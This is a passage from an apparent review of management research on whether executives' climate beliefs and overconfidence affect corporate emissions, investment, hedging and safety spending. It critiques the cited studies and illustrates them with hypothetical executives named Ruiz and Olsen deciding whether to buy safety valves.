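Climate change is the closest parallel to AI risk that management researchers have studied in any depth. In both cases, business leaders disagree about how serious the danger is, and most of the harm falls on people outside the company. Ruiz's neighbours could at least sue her if a tank ruptured, but a tonne of carbon dioxide does damage all over the world for many decades, so the company that emits it suffers almost none of the harm. Zhang (2023), in *The Effect of CEO Climate Awareness on Corporate Emissions*, cites a 2021 Yale survey in which 28% of American adults said they did not believe global warming was happening, and reasons that executives probably disagree about the climate too.

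Climate change is an imperfect parallel for AI because climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, while experts still dispute how dangerous advanced AI is. A leader of an AI company who is sceptical of the danger is therefore not necessarily ignoring the evidence.

Some ways of acting on a belief cost much more than others. Ruiz could write about the tanks in her letter to shareholders, promise to replace all the valves by 2040, appoint a head of safety, or spend $30 million on valves now. Climate researchers have studied actions of all these kinds, as well as emissions, so we can ask whether beliefs still matter when acting on them is expensive. The researchers have measured beliefs using political donations, what executives write, surveys, and the weather that executives have lived through.

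### Directors who give to green candidates

Donations to a party are only a rough guide to someone's views on the climate, so researchers studying American boards looked at which candidates directors supported. They classed a candidate for federal office as green if at least half of what environmental groups spent on that candidate was in support. Members of Congress classed as green had much better environmental voting records than those the groups opposed. The measure also differs from party affiliation, since environmental groups did not back most Democratic candidates.

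The researchers then searched for donations by about 88,500 directors of listed companies between 1990 and 2023, and found donations by 39% of them. They called directors "Light Green" if at least half of their donations in a two-year election cycle went to green candidates, and "Dark Green" if all of them did. They counted directors who gave nothing as not green, so the measure probably misses many who worry about the climate. Even so, 61% of companies had at least one green director. Utilities had the most green directors on average, and mining, oil and gas companies had the fewest.

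In the raw data, companies with no green directors reported their emissions to CDP, the main voluntary disclosure system, in about 3% of firm-years, compared with about 26% for companies with five or more. Much of this gap probably reflects size, because large companies tend to have more directors of every kind and face more pressure to report. The researchers controlled for revenue, number of employees, directors' party leanings and links with other boards, and used fixed effects for each firm and for each industry in each year. With these controls, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile in the number of Dark Green directors raised the predicted chance of reporting only from 7.26% to 8.44%. The two comparisons are not quite alike, since boards with five or more green directors are rare, but the controls evidently account for most of the gap.

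The results for two other outcomes were similar. The predicted chance of having a chief sustainability officer among the top executives rose from 8.12% to 9.26%, and the chance of joining a coalition in favour of climate action rose from 2.13% to 2.83%. Green directors made no detectable difference to whether a company joined a coalition against climate action.

The result for net-zero pledges, which are promises to reach zero net greenhouse gas emissions by a future date, looks much larger. Among 535 of the largest companies, the same move from the 10th to the 90th percentile raised the predicted chance of a pledge by 13.5 percentage points. But this estimate uses pledges from a single point in 2024, so the researchers could not include firm fixed effects. A company that has always cared about the environment and always had green directors therefore adds to the estimate for pledges but not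 to the one for reporting. The link also lost statistical significance when the researchers counted Light Green directors instead. Even on the strict measure, companies with more green directors did not set earlier target dates.

A green CEO or chair did not strengthen the effect of green directors, and neither did an environmental committee. This does not fit the expectation that beliefs matter more when powerful people share them. The researchers suggest that reporting emissions and appointing a sustainability chief are uncontroversial, so a director only has to propose them. Green directors may also reflect what a company is already like. The researchers call their evidence associational, and they calculate that a hidden factor could remove the statistical significance of the reporting result by explaining a little over 0.3% of the remaining variation in both green directors and reporting.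 They find this reassuring because none of their measured controls came close to that strength, but 0.3% is still a small share.

### Letters to shareholders

Letters to shareholders are evidence of what a CEO pays attention to, which may differ from what the CEO believes. *Does the CEO's Attention Affect How Well the Firm Performs Environmentally?* (Alshorman, Abweny and Ahmed, 2026) uses four word lists from earlier research to count environmental words in CEOs' annual letters from 2011 to 2019. The sample is 75 non-financial companies in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London. Companies whose CEOs wrote more about the environment had better environmental performance, both in the same year and later, and the link was strongest for emissions reduction. The paper describes these companies as both more committed to cutting emissions and better at it, so the result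 reflects commitment as well as the quantity of emissions cut.

Communications staff or consultants may draft the letters. Alshorman and colleagues reply that senior executives usually work on the letter together and that the CEO approves the final version. They also cite research in which letters signed by the same CEO resembled one another and differed from those of other CEOs. This is somewhat reassuring, although a CEO who stays in one job may also keep the same speechwriter. A bigger problem is that a CEO can write about the company's plans to cut emissions even if someone else made them.

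Two studies are useful for interpreting leaders' statements. Huang and colleagues found that Chinese companies did better at green innovation when managers wrote about specific environmental problems than when they wrote about the environment in general. Wagner and Fischer-Kreer examined CEOs' letters at 512 large American companies and found higher carbon emissions where the CEO focused on making gains and lower emissions where the CEO focused on avoiding losses. Counting climate words would miss this difference in general outlook.

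### Executives' own answers

In surveys, executives can answer without a speechwriter. *From trade-offs to payoffs* (de Lange and Jackson-Moore, 2024) reports that 30% of the 4,702 chief executives polled by the accounting firm PwC expected climate change to alter their business models within three years. Quartz reports that 41% of CEOs in PwC's survey said their companies had set lower hurdle rates, the minimum returns that projects must promise, for climate-friendly investments. A company might demand 10% from a new warehouse, for example, and accept 8% from solar panels. The hurdle-rate answers are close to statements about money, but a CEO loses nothing by giving a flattering one.

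Executives can be more critical when asked about their colleagues. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 38% of executives said a lack of buy-in or accountability from the CEO or other senior leaders was holding back more concrete climate action. Two-thirds expected their organisations to cut back on environmental efforts in a downturn.

Unlike one-off surveys, repeated surveys can show what happens when beliefs change. *The Effect of Coronavirus Exposure on CEO Perceptions of Climate Change* (2022) describes three surveys of 605 heads of small and medium-sized firms in Wuhan, China. The first took place in October 2019, before the COVID-19 outbreak, the second around the start of March 2020 and the third in April 2020. On a five-point scale, average concern about climate risk rose from 3.57 to 3.63 and then to 4.03, while the average for environmentally friendly behaviour rose from 3.89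 to 3.91 and then to 4.11.

The paper's questions were about household habits such as taking shorter showers, boiling only as much water as needed and sorting waste, so its findings are not evidence about corporate spending. The abstract nevertheless presents them as a change in firms' behaviour. Concern rose by about the same amount whether or not people had stayed in Wuhan, so the study cannot separate the effect of the pandemic from that of anything else that happened in those six months. The sample is also somewhat doubtful, because according to the paper many of these business leaders had gone home for a university's semester break.

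Hahn, Pioch and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Carbon-Reducing Investments?*, came closer to measuring spending by asking 85 managers, who were not necessarily chief executives, to make hypothetical investment decisions. Each manager read eight descriptions of a manufacturing company that varied in five respects: whether cutting carbon would pay off financially, how many investors cared about it, what the law required the company to disclose, how the company's emissions compared with its rivals', and whether the manager's bonus depended on emissions. The managers then chose how much to invest in cutting emissions on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant the same as other firms in the industry.

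For each additional point of concern for nature on a seven-point scale, managers chose to invest about 3.9 points more, or about a sixth of the standard deviation in their answers. The financial return, the number of climate-minded investors and the disclosure rules mattered most, and managers' personal values did not change the overall influence of these factors. More concerned managers therefore chose to invest somewhat more in each situation but still responded to the return. The average answer was 71, so the typical manager planned to outspend the industry. Not all companies can do that, and real managers would have to fund the investment.

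### Weather that executives have lived through

Some researchers look for experiences that might have made executives take climate change seriously, rather than relying on what executives say or donate. For 737 CEOs at 532 American companies, Zhang recorded whether floods, hurricanes, heat, drought, wildfires or coastal storms caused economic damage in the county where the CEO was attending college. Companies whose CEOs had been through such an event emitted 49.7 fewer tonnes of greenhouse gases from their own operations per million dollars of sales, after controlling for stable differences between firms.

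Zhang also tried to separate the effect of belief from that of experience. Few members of the public had heard of global warming before the 1980s, so a student who saw a flood in 1970 would probably have blamed bad luck. Disasters during college were associated with lower emissions per dollar of sales only among CEOs who had started college after 1980. If disasters simply made people cautious, the date should not have mattered. A severe winter during college was associated with higher emissions among CEOs who studied between 1975 and 1990, perhaps because it seemed to disprove global warming.

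The estimates are too large to take at face value, though. A reduction of 49.7 tonnes is about a third of the sample's average of 146. The estimated difference between CEOs who had experienced heat, drought or wildfire at college and those who had experienced a severe winter was 219 tonnes, more than the whole average. A few heavy polluters may account for these results. There were only about 205 more CEOs than firms, so the comparison within firms depends on roughly that many changes of CEO. Since 76.5% of the CEOs had experienced extreme weather, about 36% of random successions (2 × 0.765 × 0.235), or around 74, would involve a change in experience. In the main analysis, Zhang found no significant link between CEOs' experience of extreme weather and companies' total emissions, and a company's emissions per dollar can fall simply because its sales rise.

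In *Actions after Experiences*, Wang, Gonzalez and Sila compared the number of very hot and very cold days in the birth counties of 434 CEOs during each CEO's time in office with the number during the CEO's childhood. A board may know where a candidate grew up, but it cannot foresee the weather there, so this measure is less exposed to the matching problem. Twelve more very hot or very cold days a year were associated with emissions 44 to 71 grams lower per dollar of revenue, or 9% to 14% of the average. Unusual weather at the company's headquarters had no such effect.

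The effect appeared only at companies that few stock analysts followed, and only at those outside a climate-themed share index. Wang and colleagues think that a CEO's experience may substitute for outside attention. If investors and analysts are already pressing a company to cut emissions, it may do so whatever the CEO thinks. However, Wang and colleagues describe their method inconsistently. They rule out firm fixed effects in one passage because too few firms changed CEO, but describe results that include them in another. Without firm fixed effects, the estimates partly reflect comparisons between different kinds of company.

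A third study casts doubt on the idea that climate beliefs explain these results. Busch, Szymczak and Wagner (2025), in *Climate (In)action?*, examined 447 US-born CEOs and found that those who had lived through natural hazards early in life tended to run companies with more climate-friendly policies. They did not find this effect when they looked only at climate-related hazards, where it should have been clearest if the CEOs had drawn a lesson about the climate. Disasters may instead change people's attitudes to risk in general. Zhang's finding about 1980 favors the climate explanation, and the three studies measure experience at different ages, so the conflict remains unresolved.

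### Opinion around plants and headquarters

Local residents' views, as well as executives', might affect a company's emissions. In *Grand Challenges and Local Beliefs*, Dowell, Lyon and Pickens combined surveys of local opinion with data on emissions from large American industrial sites between 2010 and 2015. They estimated that a site in a county at the 90th percentile of concern about climate change would emit 19% less than one at the 10th percentile. The same difference in opinion around the company's headquarters was associated with 12% lower emissions.

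Greenhouse gases are a good test of belief because they do little direct harm nearby. Residents may oppose toxic fumes to protect their lungs or house prices, but those reasons hardly apply to carbon dioxide. The measure still describes the community's beliefs, and executives may disagree with their neighbours. Areas with more concern may also have stricter state rules. Opinion around the plant was associated with a larger difference than opinion around the headquarters, even though top executives usually work at headquarters. Dowell and colleagues suggest that plant managers and employees absorb local views and look harder for ways to save energy.

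Shareholders' preferences may also affect emissions. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026), in *Influence without Activism*, found that companies reduced their carbon emissions when environmentally minded public pension funds owned more of their shares. The funds did not appear to do this through shareholder proposals or votes against directors, so managers may have been trying to match their owners' preferences. A researcher who saw only the CEO's letters and the falling emissions could easily mistake the reduction for an effect of the CEO's own beliefs.

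### From words to money

If talk is cheap, we would expect beliefs to matter less as the outcome becomes more expensive. The results do not show such a pattern:

| Outcome | Evidence of belief | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Words: reporting emissions | Directors' donations | Predicted chance rises from 7.26% to 8.44% |
| Words: joining a pro-climate coalition | Directors' donations | Predicted chance rises from 2.13% to 2.83% |
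| Pledges: net-zero target | Directors' donations | 13.5 percentage points more likely, on the strict measure only |
| Staff: chief sustainability officer | Directors' donations | Predicted chance rises from 8.12% to 9.26% |
| Money: imaginary investments (Hahn and colleagues) | Managers' stated values | 3.9 points more on a 100-point scale for each point of concern |
| Emissions per dollar of sales (Zhang) | Extreme weather at college | Lower by about a third of the average |
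| Emissions per dollar of sales (Wang and colleagues) | Unusual weather in hometown | Lower by 9% to 14% of the average |
| Emissions from industrial sites (Dowell and colleagues) | Local opinion | 19% lower by plant's county, 12% by headquarters' county |

If anything, the estimates for emissions look larger than those for statements. But the comparison is unreliable because the rows differ in their evidence of belief as well as in their outcomes. Only the study of directors used the same evidence for several outcomes, and it did not measure spending. Its largest estimate, for pledges, is the only one without firm fixed effects. The emissions results depend on weather or local opinion, which could affect a company in ways unrelated to its leaders' beliefs.

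Lower emissions are not always a sign of costly effort either. Companies can reduce them by using less fuel, which may save money, or by replacing gas-fired equipment with electric equipment, which moves some of the emissions to a power station. Ruiz's $30 million valves have no such side benefit, and if all goes well they produce no visible result.

The evidence on spending is the thinnest. Srivastava, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *Firm climate investment*, surveyed finance chiefs at 2,108 British firms in 2023. They estimate from the answers that climate-related projects made up 2.5% of capital spending over the previous three years and would make up 5.5% over the next three. Larger firms and those that used a lot of energy expected to invest more. The researchers did not ask what the finance chiefs personally believed about the climate.

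Such plans can be optimistic. In 2021, firms in the same survey expected climate-related projects to make up 3.4% of capital spending over the following three years, but they later reported 2.5%. The two periods overlap only partly, but the shortfall is still a reason to be careful with the 5.5%. Srivastava and colleagues also had to convert answers such as "large positive impact" into percentages, so none of these figures comes directly from company accounts.

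Koetter and Noth (2025), in *Ecological Preferences and the Carbon Intensity of Corporate Investment*, studied investments that companies actually made, comparing the projects German manufacturing plants chose between 2005 and 2017 with local votes for the Green party. Where the party was more popular, plants chose fewer carbon-intensive projects, and investments that promoted growth while reducing emissions were 14 percentage points higher. Both results were clearer in states where the Greens held power, which suggests that regulation or public support may explain part of them. As in Dowell and colleagues' results, the beliefs are those of the community.

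Other research on green investment concentrates on prices. In *When Do Firms Invest Green?*, Dolls, Link and colleagues asked 830 German manufacturers to judge five hypothetical projects each, to learn how the level and uncertainty of future carbon prices affect their decisions. None of these studies connects an executive's own belief about climate change to the company's later spending.

A rough calculation suggests how large an effect such a study might find. The study of directors implies that a much greener board makes a company about 16% more likely to report its emissions (8.44 / 7.26). If leaders' beliefs raised climate investment in the same proportion, a British firm's climate investment would rise from 2.5% to 2.9% of its capital spending. An outsider would struggle to notice that difference at a single company, because buying one new boiler could change the figure more.

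### The retreat from climate pledges

Many chief executives condemned President Trump's 2017 announcement that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, and some resigned from presidential advisory councils. When Trump began a second withdrawal in January 2025, due to take effect a year later, heads of major corporations protested much more quietly, according to the University of Groningen's *Where have the climate CEOs gone?* (2026).

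Speaking about the climate had become riskier in the meantime, although the scientific case for concern had not weakened. Several Republican-led states had passed laws against environmental and social investing or opened investigations into banks and fund managers. Companies that took public positions on other divisive subjects had faced boycotts. The Groningen researchers argue that CEOs speak out partly from conviction and partly based on how they expect employees, investors and customers to react, so many may now keep quiet without having changed their minds.

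The same reasoning makes the 2017 statements less informative than they seemed, since criticising the withdrawal was popular with many customers and employees. A researcher who measured concern by counting words in 2017 and 2025 would find a large fall, but could not tell how much of it reflected a change in belief. Comparing companies within the same year reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a company with many government contracts has more to lose by speaking.

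Some companies have changed their targets as well as their tone. In October 2025 the fashion company Ralph Lauren dropped its goal of reaching net zero by 2040 and adopted emissions goals set every five years, according to BusinessGreen's *What do chief executives really think about climate change?*. This may not be entirely a retreat, because CEOs of large listed companies stay for about seven to nine years on average, and few who make a promise for 2040 will still be in charge then. It is easier to hold a particular CEO to a five-year goal, provided that the goal is demanding.

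Polls also suggest that companies have stayed publicly silent without cutting back their plans. BusinessGreen reported in the same month that over 60% of CEOs in a KPMG poll were confident of meeting their net-zero targets for 2030. Holder's *Global survey* reports that in a poll by Capgemini, another consultancy, eight in ten large companies planned to increase green investment and most intended to keep to their net-zero timetables. Consultancies that sell sustainability advice have an interest in such findings, and the British figures show that planned investment may not happen.

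Spending could fall even at companies whose leaders are as worried as they were in 2017. Investors have withdrawn money from climate-focused funds, and support for environmental shareholder resolutions has declined. If Kahn and colleagues are right that managers adapt to what their owners want, a change in shareholders may affect emissions more than a change in what the CEO is willing to say.

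## Overconfidence and spending on precaution

Olsen could accept everything in the consultancy's report and still not buy the valves. If he agrees that there is a 39% chance of a rupture within ten years and counts the neighbours' losses in full, the expected loss is $59 million. But if he also believes that his inspectors would catch three out of four failing tanks in time, that falls to about $15 million, or half the price of the valves. Whether that belief is good judgement or overconfidence depends on how many failing tanks the inspectors would catch.

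Finance researchers have studied overconfident executives mostly to explain investment and takeovers. A smaller group has studied hedging, workplace injuries and other outcomes more closely related to precaution.

### Overrating prospects and overrating precision

People can be overconfident about how well things will turn out, or about how accurately they can predict them. Olsen overrates his prospects if he accepts 1 in 200 as the industry average but wrongly puts his own tanks at 1 in 1,000. He would then estimate the chance of a rupture in ten years at about 10%, when the real figure is 39%. Psychologists have found that people tend to rate themselves better than average and to overestimate their influence over events (the illusion of control), and both tendencies contribute to this kind of error.

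Overprecision means giving too narrow a range of possible outcomes. Suppose Ruiz and Olsen both expect a rupture to cost the firm $50 million. Olsen is 80% sure the cost would be between $45 million and $55 million, while Ruiz thinks it could easily be anything from $20 million to $200 million. If Olsen insures the firm for $55 million, he believes there is only a 1 in 10 chance that a rupture would cost more than that. If Ruiz's range is the realistic one, the chance is much higher. Overprecision can therefore leave a firm underprotected even when its leader estimates the average cost correctly, because insurance and spare capacity matter most when things turn out much worse than average.

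### Options held too long

The most widely used measure of overconfidence relies on stock options, which let an executive buy shares at a fixed price for a set period, typically ten years. Suppose two executives, Ruiz and Olsen, each have options on 100,000 shares at $20, and five years later the shares trade at $35. Each could make $1.5 million by exercising the options and selling the shares. Their jobs, reputations and much of their wealth already depend on their firms, so a cautious person would take the money and invest it elsewhere. Ruiz does this, but Olsen keeps his options until the tenth year, which suggests he expects the share price to keep rising under his leadership.

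Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, applied this reasoning to 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Their "Longholder" measure classes CEOs as overconfident if they ever kept an option until its last year, as 85 of 661 did. Another measure covers only the 113 CEOs who at least twice had five-year-old options that Malmendier and Tate considered worth exercising, meaning that the share price was more than 67% above the exercise price. The 58 who repeatedly held on to such options counted as overconfident.

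Reasons other than overconfidence don't seem to fully explain why CEOs held their options. A CEO might hold on because he or she knows something good about the company that investors don't. Malmendier and Tate compared what CEOs earned by holding on with what they would have earned by exercising in the fifth year and buying a fund that tracked the S&P 500. The CEOs beat the index only 46% of the time. Delay also postpones tax, but that would not explain why some CEOs bought extra shares in their own companies. Procrastination doesn't fit well either, since more than two-thirds of the Longholders had made other trades in their own company's securities in the two years before the option's final year.

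Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, add that some boards forbid executives to exercise their options, and that a CEO may have hedged the risk in some other way. They compared the measure with four-hour interviews that a consulting firm had conducted with candidates for senior jobs. The interviewers did not rate overconfidence itself, but they gave Longholders lower ratings for listening, openness to criticism, organisation and keeping commitments, which roughly fits what psychologists have found about overconfident people. Longholders also got lower ratings for staying calm under pressure and moving fast, which does not fit. Only 67 of the candidates went on to run listed companies, and only nine of those were Longholders, so the study offers modest support for the measure at best.

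In research on precaution, the most troublesome alternative to overconfidence is a taste for risk. A CEO who enjoys risk might hold options for ten years and also put off spending on the valves while judging both risks correctly. Malmendier and Tate answer that a taste for risk should make a CEO more willing to borrow, so the firm's investment should depend less on its cash, but they found that it depended more. That answer is reasonable for investment but does not apply to accidents, because risk-lovers and overconfident people would behave in much the same way there.

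### More investment, but in what?

Overconfident CEOs overestimate what their projects will earn. If Olsen inflates every return by 20%, he expects $32.4 million from a $30 million project that will bring in $27 million, and he goes ahead. He also thinks investors undervalue his company, so he is reluctant to raise money by selling new shares. His investment therefore depends on how much cash the firm has. Malmendier and Tate found this pattern, most strongly in firms that relied on selling shares. Later studies found that overconfident CEOs also spend more on research and acquisitions.

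A CEO who overrates the firm's prospects tends to overvalue growth projects and undervalue safety projects, because the benefit of a safety project is avoiding a loss that the CEO doesn't expect. Overconfidence therefore doesn't necessarily raise spending on both. If Olsen has $30 million in cash and won't sell shares, any money spent on a new production line can't be spent on the valves.

Paying executives in shares does not solve this problem. Malmendier and Tate point out that overconfident CEOs already believe they are acting in shareholders' interests, so they may need a more active board or limits on how they use the firm's cash.

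### Forecast ranges that are too narrow

Option holdings are a poor measure of overprecision. Someone who underestimates how much a share price will move should value an option less, and so has less reason to keep it. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, measured overprecision directly by asking American finance chiefs to forecast the return on the S&P 500 over the next year. Each gave a best guess, a low figure that they thought the return had a 1 in 10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding. For example, a finance chief who answered 6%, −2% and 12% was claiming to be 80% sure that the return would be between −2% and 12%.

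If the finance chiefs had judged their own accuracy correctly, about 80% of their ranges would have contained the actual return. Only 36% of the more than 13,300 forecasts made between 2001 and 2011 did. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of actual one-year returns spanned 42.2 points.

The 36% depends heavily on a few bad years, because the decade included two stock market crashes and everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return. But even in the calmest quarters, only 59% of returns fell within the ranges, and just 3.4% of finance chiefs gave ranges wider than 42.2 points. The ranges widened when markets were turbulent, but not enough, and misses were most frequent then. An executive's worst case is therefore least reliable for planning when conditions are already bad.

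Finance chiefs become less overconfident with experience, but only slowly. Benefits Canada, a trade publication, reports on a follow-up study in which those whose forecast ranges had missed the actual outcome widened their ranges by about 7.5 points on average, but needed to add another 23.1 points. Even the finance chiefs with the longest track records still gave ranges that were too narrow.

Ben-David and colleagues found that finance chiefs who forecast narrow ranges for the stock market also did so for their own firms' projects, and that their firms tended to invest more and carry more debt. Investment rose after these finance chiefs took office, but the researchers do not claim that overprecision (giving ranges that are too narrow) caused the rise. A board planning to expand may have preferred a decisive finance chief.

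Overestimation and overprecision do not necessarily occur in the same people. Kaplan and colleagues found that CEOs whose earnings forecasts proved too high resembled Longholders in the interviews, but those who forecast a single figure rather than a range did not. A study that uses options to measure overconfidence therefore can't establish whether a leader plans for a wide enough range of outcomes.

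### Gold miners after gains and losses

Hedging is a form of precaution that researchers can measure precisely. A mining company that expects to produce 100,000 ounces of gold next year might agree now to sell 50,000 of them at $400 an ounce. Its hedge ratio is then 50%, and a fall in the gold price will hurt it only half as much. If its managers think gold is about to rise, they may cut the hedge ratio to 20%. If gold then reaches $450, the firm earns an extra $50 on each of the 30,000 ounces it no longer hedges, a speculative gain of $1.5 million compared with the original hedge.

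Adam, Fernando and Golubeva (2015), in *Managerial overconfidence and corporate risk management*, studied how managers responded to such gains and losses, using quarterly data on 92 North American gold miners from 1989 to 1999. They measured speculation by how sharply the hedge ratio changed:

speculation = | ln(hedge ratio at end of quarter / hedge ratio at start of quarter) |

Firms speculated more after speculative gains. When a firm's gain was one standard deviation larger, its speculation using one-year contracts in the next quarter was higher by 22.5% of the average. Losses were not followed by a matching decrease, and larger losses were associated with more speculation using one-year contracts.

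Adam and colleagues attribute this to self-attribution, which means crediting success to one's own skill and blaming failure on bad luck. Managers who were learning sensibly about their ability to predict gold prices would become bolder after gains and more cautious after losses, but these managers responded only to gains. Their speculation earned about nothing on average, so there was little sign that they had any skill. The pattern remained after controls for the firms' finances, so extra cash from the gains does not seem to explain it.

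The explanation is still an inference, because nobody asked the managers why they thought they had won or lost. Some of those who speculated more after losses may have done so to win the money back, rather than because they blamed luck.

The study also does not show whether overconfident managers left their firms with too little protection, because its measure captures the size of a change in hedging but not its direction. A firm that cuts its hedge ratio from 50% to 20% gets the same score, 0.92, as one that raises it from 20% to 50%, although the second firm has become much safer. Adam and colleagues found that managers changed their protection more after gains, but did not establish whether they reduced it.

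Still, self-attribution could plausibly affect safety spending, because a year without an accident is easy to mistake for proof of good management. Suppose Olsen at first thinks it equally likely that his tanks have the consultancy's failure rate of 1 in 200 a year or a better rate of 1 in 1,000. The chance of ten years without a rupture is 61% at the worse rate and 90% at the better one, so after ten such years the probability that he has the better tanks should rise only from 50% to 60% (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.61)). If he credits all ten years to his own management, he will become much more confident than that.

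### Controls and a taste for risk

Firms that speculate more can also spend more on controls. *Taking a view* (2014) used a confidential survey to find out which firms speculated with derivatives. Speculation was more common where managers had more power and shareholders had fewer rights, but the speculating firms also had more extensive controls and monitoring for derivatives. A firm that takes larger positions has more to monitor, so a large control budget is not good evidence of a cautious leader. Investors could not have used company disclosures to identify the firms that admitted in the survey to speculating.

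Executives' attitudes to risk also seem to matter. Bodnar, Giambona and colleagues (2019), in *A View Inside Corporate Risk Management*, surveyed the managers who make hedging decisions and concluded that their own risk aversion, together with other traits, plays a key role in those decisions. Risk-averse executives were also more likely to estimate their firms' exposure using fat-tailed distributions, which give extreme events a higher probability than a normal distribution does. So executives who dislike risk may also perceive more of it, and it would be hard to tell from their hedging whether the dislike or the perception was responsible.

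Two studies found contrary evidence. In *CEO Risk Preferences and Hedging Decisions*, Doukas and Mandal inferred CEOs' attitudes to risk from their pay and pensions over five years and found no influence on hedging. But pay is an indirect measure, because the board usually sets it and may be trying to change the CEO's attitude. *The Theory and Practice of Corporate Risk Management*, by Giambona, Graham and colleagues, reports another survey, of more than 1,100 risk managers. Almost 90% of those outside the financial sector said they hedged to increase expected cash flow. However, managers may prefer to give business reasons for choices that also suit them personally.

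### Injuries and accidents

The evidence on workplace safety is the closest to the valve decision, and it is mixed. In *Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?*, Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2023) found higher injury rates at firms with overconfident CEOs, and traced them to heavier workloads and a poor safety culture. The link was stronger where headquarters made more of the decisions and where employee turnover was higher. It was weaker where unions were strong and where corporate governance was effective, which fits Malmendier and Tate's argument that boards can restrain an overconfident CEO.

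Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2018) found the opposite in *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents*, using accident records from 1992 to 2015. About 22% of firms had an industrial accident in a given year, and firms with more confident CEOs had fewer. The researchers attribute this to overinvestment by overconfident CEOs, since new machinery is usually safer than old. If so, Olsen might replace his tanks because he wants a bigger plant, and the neighbours would be safer even though that wasn't his aim.

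Some of their results support this explanation. The difference between overconfident and other CEOs shrank after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened oversight of American companies and, according to earlier research by some of the same authors, led overconfident CEOs to invest less. Another result is harder to reconcile with the explanation. The reduction in accidents was largest at firms that were short of cash or had trouble borrowing, but in Malmendier and Tate's model, overconfident CEOs hold back investment at such firms, at least if raising money means selling shares. Banerjee and colleagues argue that these CEOs keep investing by borrowing on strict terms.

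Both findings could be correct, since a firm can buy modern equipment and also overwork the people who use it. Industrial accident counts would mostly reflect the equipment, while injury rates would also include strains and falls among tired staff. If so, an overconfident leader's effect on safety depends on whether growth happens to replace the source of danger. It would replace old tanks that the firm must scrap to expand, but not a hazard that grows along with the business.

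### Social responsibility and emissions

In the studies that Wernicke and colleagues cite, firms led by CEOs with hubris tended to have lower CSR scores. The World Economic Forum's *Overconfident bosses don't just look bad, they're worse for society* (2016), which describes a study of 2,138 American firms and 3,478 CEOs, says that CSR works partly like insurance because markets are more lenient with a responsible firm that suffers a setback. Leaders who don't expect setbacks therefore see less need for CSR.

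By contrast, Das and Saha (2025), in *Leading Organisational Sustainability*, linked CEO optimism to lower greenhouse gas emissions at 1,600 listed American firms between 2010 and 2020. They argue that optimists see cutting emissions as an opportunity and are willing to invest for the long term. The estimated effect is small. With fixed effects for firms and years, a one-point rise in optimism was associated with about 2.8% lower emissions, compared with about 21% without those controls. They also report a significant reduction in emissions per dollar of revenue, but that estimate is 1.3 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of about 2.

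Das and Saha define optimism as a general expectation that things will go well, as distinct from an inflated belief in oneself. Yet they measure it with stock options, which other researchers use to measure overconfidence. Their score is the average percentage by which the share price exceeds the strike price of the CEO's unexercised options, so it rises whenever the shares do, even if the CEO's outlook stays the same. A firm whose shares have doubled may spend more on cleaner equipment simply because it has more money.

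### Confidence in handling a known danger

Olsen's reasoning at the start of this section fits a simple formula:

expected loss = chance of failure × damage × share of failures that nobody catches in time

A leader's belief about the danger covers the chance and the damage. Confidence in handling the danger affects the last term, and can offset a great deal of worry. Because Olsen trusts the inspectors, he expects a loss of $15 million. If a new report convinced him that the danger was twice as great, he would expect a loss of just under $30 million and still not buy the valves. But if the inspectors would catch only one failing tank in five, the expected loss is $47 million on the original figures for chance and damage. Not buying the valves is then an expensive mistake, even though Olsen would describe the danger accurately if asked.

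Some evidence suggests that people reason this way. Malmendier and Tate cite research suggesting that CEOs who pick a project themselves tend to believe they can control its outcome and to underestimate the chance of failure. Kaplan and colleagues cite a study by Vancouver and Kendall in which people who believed more strongly in their own ability to perform prepared less.

Confidence in a precaution can also raise spending on it. Suppose Ruiz puts the expected loss at $59 million but thinks the valves would prevent only a third of it. The valves would then be worth about $20 million to her, and she would not pay $30 million for them. With enough confidence in them, she would buy them. A leader who says "we can manage this" might mean that the firm can cope as it is, which implies spending less on precaution, or that it has found a remedy worth paying for, which implies spending more.

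None of these studies recorded both how dangerous executives thought a hazard was and how well they thought they could handle it, so we don't know how much this effect changes real budgets. An outsider who could question Olsen would need to ask how likely a tank is to fail, how often his inspectors would catch the failure, and how well the valves would work. It would also help to ask for examples, because a record of inspectors finding cracked tanks in time would justify Olsen's confidence better than ten years without a rupture.

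## Formative experiences and corporate risk-taking

A leader's estimate of a danger, or confidence in handling it, may come from experiences long before their current job. Researchers call the lasting effect of a formative period "imprinting", and they also use the term for the lasting effect of founding conditions on a company.

Researchers study executives' life histories mainly because the events came before the executives ran their firms. A CEO's donations and letters to shareholders may reflect the firm the CEO already runs, but the firm cannot have caused a flood that hit the CEO's home town forty years earlier. Natural disasters are also useful because, according to *Early-Life Disaster Exposure and the Investment Response to Monetary Policy* (2025), they are sudden shocks whose severity researchers can measure.

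### The Depression and military service

Malmendier, Tate and Yan (2011), in *Overconfidence and Early-life Experiences*, studied large American companies between 1980 and 1994. They expected CEOs born in the 1920s, who grew up during the Great Depression, to distrust banks and stock markets. These CEOs borrowed less than the tax savings on debt would have justified, and relied on money their firms had earned rather than selling more shares. Journalists were also more likely to call them cautious or conservative.

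The weakness of this evidence is that it measures experience by decade of birth. That generation shared other experiences besides the Depression, and many of the men were old enough to fight in the Second World War.

Military service seemed to have the opposite effect. Malmendier and colleagues found that firms carried more debt under CEOs who had served than under the CEOs before or after them, particularly when the CEO was a veteran of the Second World War. That result is more convincing because many of those veterans were drafted. Malmendier and colleagues cite research suggesting that combat makes people more confident that they can handle risky situations.

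Benmelech and Frydman (2014), in *Military CEOs*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They also used differences in the likelihood of serving that did not depend on personal choice, and found that CEOs with military experience invested less and performed better in industry downturns. They found no effect on acquisitions or dividends, and in a summary of the work, also called *Military CEOs*, they describe the evidence for conservative policies as "suggestive but not conclusive". A firm can borrow more while investing less, so both sets of results may be right. But a forecaster who knew only that Olsen had served in the army could not tell whether to expect him to take more risk or less.

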